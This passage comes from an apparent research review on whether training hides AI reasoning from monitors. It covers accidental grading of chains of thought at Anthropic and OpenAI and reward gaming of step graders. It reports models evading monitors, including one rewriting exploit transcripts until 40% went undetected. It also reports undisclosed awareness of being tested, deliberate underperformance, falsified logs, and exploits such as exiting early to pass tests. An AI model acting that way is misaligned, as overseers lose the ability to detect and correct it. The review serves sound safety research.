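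The estimate is shakier than those numbers suggest. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the existing tasks were too easy to show where its ability runs out. Fitting a curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, and the fitted curve was roughly

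success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the time a person would need, in minutes. The curve is shallow. It gives 80% success on tasks of 1.5 minutes, 50% at 18.7 minutes, and still about 26% at two hours, even though the researchers had assumed zero on the imaginary two-hour tasks. A single curve evidently doesn't describe the results well. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, the horizon could come out at 43 minutes.

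The plain scores are better evidence of a change. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Without written reasoning, scores rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics problems, from 54% to 79% on Codeforces programming problems, and from 1% to 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Astra still did poorly on some tasks that take a person only a few minutes, solving 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the similar KenKen puzzles. The models received different instructions, which may explain part of the gain.

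Meaningless text also helped Astra. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on the competition mathematics by about 12 points. Liu and colleagues had noted that productive rows of dots had so far appeared only in heavily finetuned models. Astra benefited from the numbers without special finetuning, although the researchers, not the model, wrote them. The benefit was not general, since adding ten such numbers lowered its score on one test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

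### From ability to ordinary use

These results measure what Astra can do when told not to write its reasoning. They are not evidence that it leaves its reasoning unwritten in ordinary use, because a model that has learned to write long chains of thought may keep writing them even when it doesn't need to. To find out, researchers have to observe models working without that instruction.

Evidence about what finished models leave unwritten is thinner and harder to interpret. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that nobody had intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). This doesn't show that Astra is hiding anything, because a more capable model may need fewer steps for the same task. OpenAI also says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade its monitors. In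 OpenAI's evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

Hint tests come closer to measuring what a model habitually leaves out, since nobody tells it not to mention the hint. But they can't show that the model decided to conceal it. The model may have treated the hint as too obvious to mention, or may not represent the hint's influence in a form it can report. The difference matters less to someone monitoring a coding agent, because the exploit is missing from the text either way.

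Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how worried to be. One argued that even four minutes of human planning would be enough to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is not enough to plan a long deception against good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

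Cheating on a unit test is much easier. In the UK AI Security Institute's earlier test, models almost always found an exploit without reasoning first. A horizon measured in human time may also understate what a model can do with an exploit it only has to recall. A limit on unwritten reasoning therefore offers more protection against exploits that a model has to work out during RL than against those it learned in pretraining.

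The formula from the theory section depends on how well a silent exploit would work and on its starting frequency, but measurements of ability help estimate only the first.

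## Records of reasoning graded by accident in commercial training

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally been able to read models' chains of thought during RL. The affected models were commercial products, trained at far greater scale than those in the controlled experiments that penalized reasoning. But nobody designed these runs as experiments, so most have no matching model trained without the fault.

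### What a grader does with reasoning it can read

A developer who penalises reasoning about cheating tells the grader to look for such reasoning. In the accidental cases, the graders were scoring something else but received the reasoning along with the work. This puts pressure on the reasoning only if it can change the grade for the same work. The reasoning would not affect a program that compares a number with the right answer. But a language model that gives an overall rating might mark down a spreadsheet if the reasoning mentioned inventing a column, or mark it up if the reasoning sounded careful.

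For a stated exploit, the average penalty is

share of attempts exposed × chance that the grader reacts × points deducted

Suppose that, in the theory section's coding example, a grader can read the reasoning in 8% of attempts and takes 1 point off for one in ten of the stated exploits it sees. The average penalty is 0.008 points. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the ratio of stated to silent exploits by exp(−0.008/0.2), or about 0.96, which lowers the ratio from 9 to about 8.6. Someone reading the transcripts probably wouldn't notice. With β at 0.002, the factor is about 0.018, and silent exploits outnumber stated ones by six to one. A weak pressure can therefore have a large effect if training is long enough and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

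This calculation spreads the penalty over all attempts. If the exposed attempts all come from one recognisable kind of task, stated exploits on those tasks lose 0.1 points on average, and the penalty affects other tasks only if the model generalises.

### The fault at Anthropic

In its 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. In some cases, the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score responses. The error occurred only in graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but that the error might plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely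 or keep secrets.

Anthropic's tests are inconclusive. Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which is evidence against a private code but wouldn't show whether the model had left something out. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, it succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over long conversations. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and both models had the fault, so comparing them can't isolate the fault's effect.

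Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports a finding from interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning. This is evidence of unverbalized reasoning, but again it is not evidence that the grading error caused it.

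Anthropic also described less direct influences on the reasoning. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the much earlier models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the chain of thought had also selected some of the transcripts. So even without the technical error, a Claude model's chain of thought would not have been wholly unsupervised.

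Anthropic reported some reward hacking of kinds seen in earlier runs and said it had reduced the direct effects but not eliminated them. It tested part of its monitoring on a set of realistic exploits and detected about 90% of them often enough for them to count as severe issues. The monitoring was unreliable on some exploits in which a model did only the part of a task that would be graded. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected exploits. All of them still counted as severe after a single attempt, but about 40% no longer did after up to ten rounds in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitoring, but the result suggests what such training might teach.

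The risk update discusses misbehaviour that a model learns in pretraining and that later training fails to suppress, but it doesn't separate exploits learned in pretraining from those found during RL. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests. Its remedy took several months to develop and used new training data that differed greatly from the tests. Blackmail isn't an exploit of a grader, but the case shows that later training can leave a habit from pretraining in place.

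Anthropic added RL tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding other misconduct, such as gaining unauthorised access. Completing the task brought no reward, so the model had no incentive to misbehave more discreetly. This removes the reward that sustained silent exploits in the theory section's example.

### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* mainly criticizes Anthropic for letting such errors recur. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to oversight in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether preventing this was a priority. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 stating that it had continued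 its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The larger error affected the next releases, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A stated policy is evidence of what a company intends, but outsiders also need to know how the company checks that the policy is followed.

Redwood argues that checking would have taken little effort. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one. The earlier fault would have been much harder to find this way, since a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including it. Developers can also change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that finding the larger fault would have taken a few hours, and building a reasonably reliable safeguard a couple of person-weeks. However, it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculation.

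If training has made the reasoning misleading, researchers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models that learn from the transcripts could inherit the problem. Redwood also worries that companies will make more such errors as AI systems do more of the development work. But it does not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely heavily on readable reasoning. Anthropic wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general.

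In the discussion under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a reader argued that the error probably had no effect, because office and interface tasks are graded on whether the model finished the job, not on its reasoning. A reply argued that developers often include general standards of conduct in a reward model's instructions, and that even a grader judging only the task would naturally penalise a stated plan to cheat on it. Which argument is right depends on the graders' instructions and on how many graders were language models.

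Another reader wondered whether control over the reasoning differed between software tasks, which the error didn't affect, and the three affected areas. That comparison could roughly substitute for an untreated model. But the areas differ in other ways, so the comparison would have to be repeated in a model without the error. It would also miss any effect that had spread to all the areas.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do largely because of training pressure. He also guesses that accidental grading was not the main cause. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training that refines answers may also refine the reasoning. Greenblatt expects such pressure mostly to affect how readily a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, rather than how much it can do without writing.

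### OpenAI's search through its own runs

The criticism of Anthropic included praise for OpenAI, which had apparently kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, scanned its earlier runs, and found that some graders had been able to read the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where these graders had scored 1.5% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

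Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence from OpenAI, which shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publication. OpenAI compared grades given with and without access to the reasoning. They agreed about as often as grades from two graders that both lacked access to it but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. The retraining provided the matched comparison that the Anthropic case lacks, but OpenAI did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

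Further experiments deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, for instance to make it sound more confident. The amount of RL tested was not enough to change the targeted properties, even though all but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have reduced monitorability substantially.

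Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3% of attempts, in which case the comparison could not rule out that access changed 1% of grades. Over a very large run, that might be enough to matter. If the effect of training is proportional to the pressure, a run whose grades depend one ten-thousandth as much on the reasoning would need ten thousand times as many attempts to produce the same change. Commercial runs may be that large, but OpenAI treats the size of its runs as a trade secret.

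Redwood gives a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and graders gave those attempts lower scores. That would be about 15 attempts in a million across the training. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood gives a tentative 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of such goals or of something similarly worrying. Even then, it thinks the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do serious damage, though developers would lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model.

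A rare exploit could disappear from the reasoning in the same way. The evidence in Redwood's review covers grades and monitorability, but not how often the models exploited their tasks with and without the grading.

The two reviews differ partly because OpenAI had searched for its fault, tested for damage, and added details at Redwood's request. Redwood still said the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of publishing only favourable results. Such results matter more at OpenAI because Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Redwood also warned against focusing only on accidental grading, because pressure on outputs and training on older models' transcripts could plausibly do more harm.

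### Reasoning about the grader

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, also tracks one kind of incriminating thought over time in commercial training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or watched when the task itself doesn't raise the subject. For example, one model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

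They examined part of the RL that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general increased on tests of both alignment and ability, even in one environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length. RL made such reasoning more visible during this training, much as the unpenalised agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment began stating its plans more plainly.

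The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. It also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety testing. That association probably came from text the model was trained on, although the study doesn't trace its origin.

Later training, including training for alignment, had mixed effects. The table compares o3 near the end of the capability training with the released version.

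| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Metagaming barely changed on the impossible coding task, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%. The sharp drop on the log test could mean that the model had become honest for good reasons, or that it still thought about being caught but no longer wrote this down. It was not yet clear which. Misaligned actions also fell, so this is not obfuscation. But if the model behaves well only because it expects to be watched, it might stop when it thinks nobody is watching.

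The study provides little direct evidence about exploits. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks during the period it covers, even though talk about graders increased.

### What open-weight developers disclose

Some developers grade reasoning on purpose. Those that release their models' weights often publish an outline of the training, but many don't say whether the graders could read the chain of thought.

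DeepSeek's account of R1 is among the clearest records of reasoning being graded in commercial training. The company first finetuned the model on long chains of thought that it had filtered and edited for readability. During RL on reasoning problems, it rewarded correct answers and also reasoning that kept to one language. In a final round of RL, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the answer, but the one for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well. MiniMax went further with M1 and trained its chain of thought heavily against a reward model. M1 learned to produce long reasoning because the reward model scored it higher, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during the run.

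For Qwen3, Alibaba removed reasoning from the initial finetuning data if it showed guesswork or did not match the final answer. It did not say whether the graders in the last stage of RL read the reasoning. The accounts of GLM-4.5, Llama Nemotron and Kimi K2 omit similar details.

Most of this grading targets readability or harmlessness rather than cheating, but it could still affect whether exploits are mentioned in the reasoning. If a developer keeps solutions that pass a test and discards those whose reasoning looks bad, the filter may remove exploits stated in the reasoning while keeping silent ones. The next model would then start RL with a higher ratio of silent to stated exploits, and the example in the theory section shows how much depends on that ratio.

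None of these developers has published a version of its model trained without the grading, so nobody can measure the grading's effect. This also affects several of the controlled experiments described earlier, which started from Qwen3 models. When one of those models used an exploit without mentioning it, training before the experiment may have been part of the cause.

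## Benchmark evidence on what step-level rewards cost in ability

Developers will be more willing to supervise a model's steps if doing so doesn't make the model less capable. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare rewarding steps with rewarding only correct final answers by counting how many problems the resulting models solve. The researchers were not studying exploits known from pretraining, and nearly all the gaming they report developed during RL, as models learned what their graders scored highly.

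### How a grader of steps works

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built an early one for school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions written by another model. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers trained the reward model to predict the resulting 9,856 labels.

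A model can replace the annotators by continuing many times from the same step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is valid.

Developers can use the finished grader to choose among complete solutions, choose each next step from several candidates, or supply the reward for RL. The first two uses leave the solver (the model that writes the solutions) unchanged, while RL trains it, so it can learn what earns a high score.

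### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate human-written solutions, which they counted as process supervision, and another by RL on final answers alone. The two did about equally well, getting 22.3% and 23.5% of final answers wrong. But among solutions with right answers, 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's contained a mistaken step, compared with 19.8% of the RL-trained model's. One solution to a problem about face masks got the right total by assuming that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for mistaken steps are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed.

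Step labels mattered less than this suggests. After RL with the step-trained grader, 12.9% of answers were wrong and 3.8% of the correct ones rested on a mistaken step. With a grader trained only on whether final answers were right, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. The answer-trained grader's verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this result may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers.

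*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. Its step-trained grader estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. Four steps at 0.95 give 0.81, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained grader picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two graders had learned from different data, but step supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for both.

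OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. The announcement described rewarding a model for each correct step. In the experiments, however, Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions can make any one solution at most 1,860 times as likely to appear, and it doesn't change the solver. The result is good evidence that step labels produce better judges of finished solutions, but the experiments didn't test what happens when a solver is trained on those judges' scores.

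### When the solver trains on the scores

Ordinary RL credits each step with its own reward and the rewards of later steps, so a solver can raise its total just by writing more steps. For example, a correct solution with five steps that score 0.9 each totals 4.5, while twenty vague remarks about how to approach the problem, at 0.8 each, total 16.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of failure in *Stop Summation* when they trained a grader on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it for RL. With summed scores, training collapsed almost at once, and the solver learned to write about its approach without solving the problem. They then replaced the sum with the lowest score in the solution, which is 0.9 for the five steps above and 0.8 for the twenty remarks. Models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on answer checks, with 30% as many training steps.

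Taking the lowest score removes the reward for padding, but it favours very short solutions. A single harmless sentence that scores 0.95 would beat both solutions in the example. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found this problem with a grader from Alibaba's Qwen family. Within 100 steps of RL, their solver was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned a perfect score while its accuracy dropped to zero. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step or none. They got their best model by adding answer checks for 10% of the reward data, which made gaming less of a problem.

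Tiwari and colleagues' other grader, from Skywork, estimated the chance of success at each step. The solver's score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To see what the grader was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained solver's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained solver, so 43% of the gain from training depended on style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better mathematics.

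The conditions were harsh because the solver had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from AIME, so RL had very few correct solutions to strengthen. The theory section described the same imbalance in coding, where an exploit spreads most easily if honest work is seldom rewarded. The solver could already write fluent mathematical prose before RL, but it probably discovered the graders' particular weaknesses during RL.

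### Step scores compared with answer checks

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome rewards still dominate language model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the usual trade-off: step rewards provide more frequent feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to game if badly specified. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed R1.

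In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Reward during RL | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary step grader | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
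| Conditional step grader | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Conditional grader and answer checks | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 72.5 |

Solvers trained with the ordinary step grader were less accurate than those trained with answer checks on all six benchmarks. During training, the grader's scores for the solver's work rose as accuracy fell, and the answers became long and repetitive. Solvers trained with the researchers' own conditional grader were more accurate than those trained with answer checks on all six, but some of the margins are small. The largest gap, 13.3 points, is on AIME, which has 30 questions a year, so it amounts to four questions.

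The conditional grader estimates hₜ, the chance that a solution goes irretrievably wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The reward for the step is

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ)

This is never above zero, so padding can't raise the total. The rewards for all the steps add up to

log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)]

which is the logarithm of the grader's estimate that the final answer will be correct.

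In effect, the conditional grader divides a predicted outcome among the steps. It needs no answer checks during RL, but it was trained on labels for whether each solution reached the right answer. This link to the outcome probably explains much of its success, but it would be a weakness in a task with an exploit. If a developer trained such a grader on coding attempts and labeled every attempt that passed the tests as correct, an accurate grader would give the highest possible total to an attempt that passed by calling exit(0). The MONA researchers considered approval based on predicted results less safe for the same reason. A step reward can therefore do well on benchmarks without protecting against exploits at all.

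Smaller studies give mixed results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school word problems and rewarded steps that matched a reference solution. It solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the answer. But a mixture with 10% of the weight on steps scored 49.3%, worse than rewarding only the answer. They report in the abstract that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but their detailed results contradict this. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 40% for the model rewarded only for its answers. The highest figure, 60%, came from a mixture with 90% of the weight on steps.

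*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding steps did not help on linear algebra or logical inference problems at any of three model sizes, whether the rewards came from rules, model judges or measures of the solver's uncertainty. The rewards that seemed plausible differed greatly between the two kinds of problem.

### Graders that misread long reasoning

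Most process reward models were trained on tidy worked solutions, but current reasoning models write long, exploratory chains of thought. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Qwen process reward model could still help. Each of seven models wrote five candidates for every step, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. They did not train the seven models on the scores.

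Four ordinary mathematics models improved on all three benchmarks. The accuracy of three reasoning models fell by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, a DeepSeek model's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 24% to 41.5%. That gain is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the grader consistently fails to help reasoning models.

To explain the losses, the researchers looked inside the grader for features that responded more strongly to the reasoning models' text. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and ten to mathematical content. A developer who used this grader on a chain of thought would therefore partly be grading its formatting. The researchers tested just one grader, however, and training it on longer reasoning might fix the problem.

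### Better reasoning from answer checks alone

Step grading would have a stronger claim to be necessary if rewarding answers left reasoning no better than before. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it usually improves reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a right answer earns 1 point, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Compared with that average, the two kinds of attempt earn

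correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)

RL strengthens attempts that earn more reward than average. So if correct reasoning earns a higher average reward (α) than faulty reasoning (β), RL makes correct reasoning more common, even though nobody grades the steps. For example, if the share of attempts with correct reasoning (p) is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.34. Correct reasoning then earns 0.56 more than average, and faulty reasoning earns 0.24 less.

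An exploit reverses the sign of the advantage for correct reasoning. In the theory section's coding example, 90% of attempts are honest and pass 2% of the time, while early exits always pass. If honest work counts as correct reasoning, α = 0.02 and β = 1, so honest attempts earn about 0.10 below average and exploits earn about 0.88 above it. Outcome rewards should therefore spread the exploit, by the same argument that makes step grading look unnecessary in mathematics.

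Wen and colleagues also measured the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge its reasoning. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from early in training. But on problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the median share was only about 0.7. Answer checks can't raise it further, because when every attempt earns the same reward, RL has no basis for favoring the attempts with sound reasoning. Step grading could still help correct the remaining flawed reasoning, though most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on it. The closest the benchmark literature comes to the question of exploits learned in pretraining is Wen and colleagues' suggestion that a model may retain biases and false beliefs from pretraining in reasoning that still reaches the right answer, and that RL could then reinforce them.

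Bad reasoning succeeds much more often on some tasks than on others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers and valid reasoning almost always went together on MATH-500, because so many wrong answers are possible. When models had to pick the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time, one 7-billion-parameter model often reached the right verdict through a flawed critique, at a measured rate of 44%. A coding task with a loophole is more like picking between two responses than like MATH-500, because bad work can pass easily. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) reports that existing reward methods give lucky guesses about as much reward as sound solutions.

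A model can bring few exploits from pretraining to a mathematics problem whose answer is checked, and the main one is recalling the answer. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that some of their test problems probably appeared in the pretraining text, but expected this to affect all their methods similarly. None of these studies tested whether step grading discourages a model from recalling an answer and then writing a derivation to fit it.

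### What developers pay, and what researchers have measured

The best-documented drawback of step-level rewards is the amount of labelling they need. Lightman and colleagues' final dataset had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions for annotators to label would make each label about 2.6 times as useful. Using a fraction of the labels can also give much of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues used their grader to pick the best of 128 solutions, accuracy on MATH500 was 38.2% with a grader trained without labels for where mistakes began, 47.6% with a tenth of those labels, and 56.6% with all of them, so a tenth of the labels gave about half the gain.

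*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes training a step grader from final-answer labels alone, by assuming that a solution with a right answer contains no wrong steps. This method saves annotators' time, but for a coding agent it would label every step of a successful exploit as correct. Someone has to recognise the exploit to avoid this mistake, so the labels that matter most here are also among the hardest to produce without much annotator time.

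Researchers have only partly measured how much computation is required. Dontsov and colleagues needed an average of 30 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each model, and the reasoning models mostly scored lower as a result. Cheng and colleagues needed 70% fewer training steps, but that figure excludes the computation used to train and run the grader.

None of these studies measured how many good strategies a model loses because its overseer can't recognise them. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the concern with chip design, where RL can optimise a layout for measured power use and area, but grading each step would require detailed expert knowledge. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that step graders tend to select responses with similar underlying patterns. This suggests that step grading may narrow the range of methods, but it doesn't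 show that the graders rejected better ones. The MONA agents' lower training reward doesn't measure the loss of good strategies either, because their tasks didn't require unfamiliar ones.

Keeping reasoning readable also reduces ability, a loss that Baker and colleagues called the monitorability tax. Their coding agent produced fewer genuine solutions when they didn't penalise its reasoning. The mathematics benchmarks can't measure this loss because they only test whether answers are right and sometimes whether the written steps are valid. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that those steps need not represent the reasoning inside the model.
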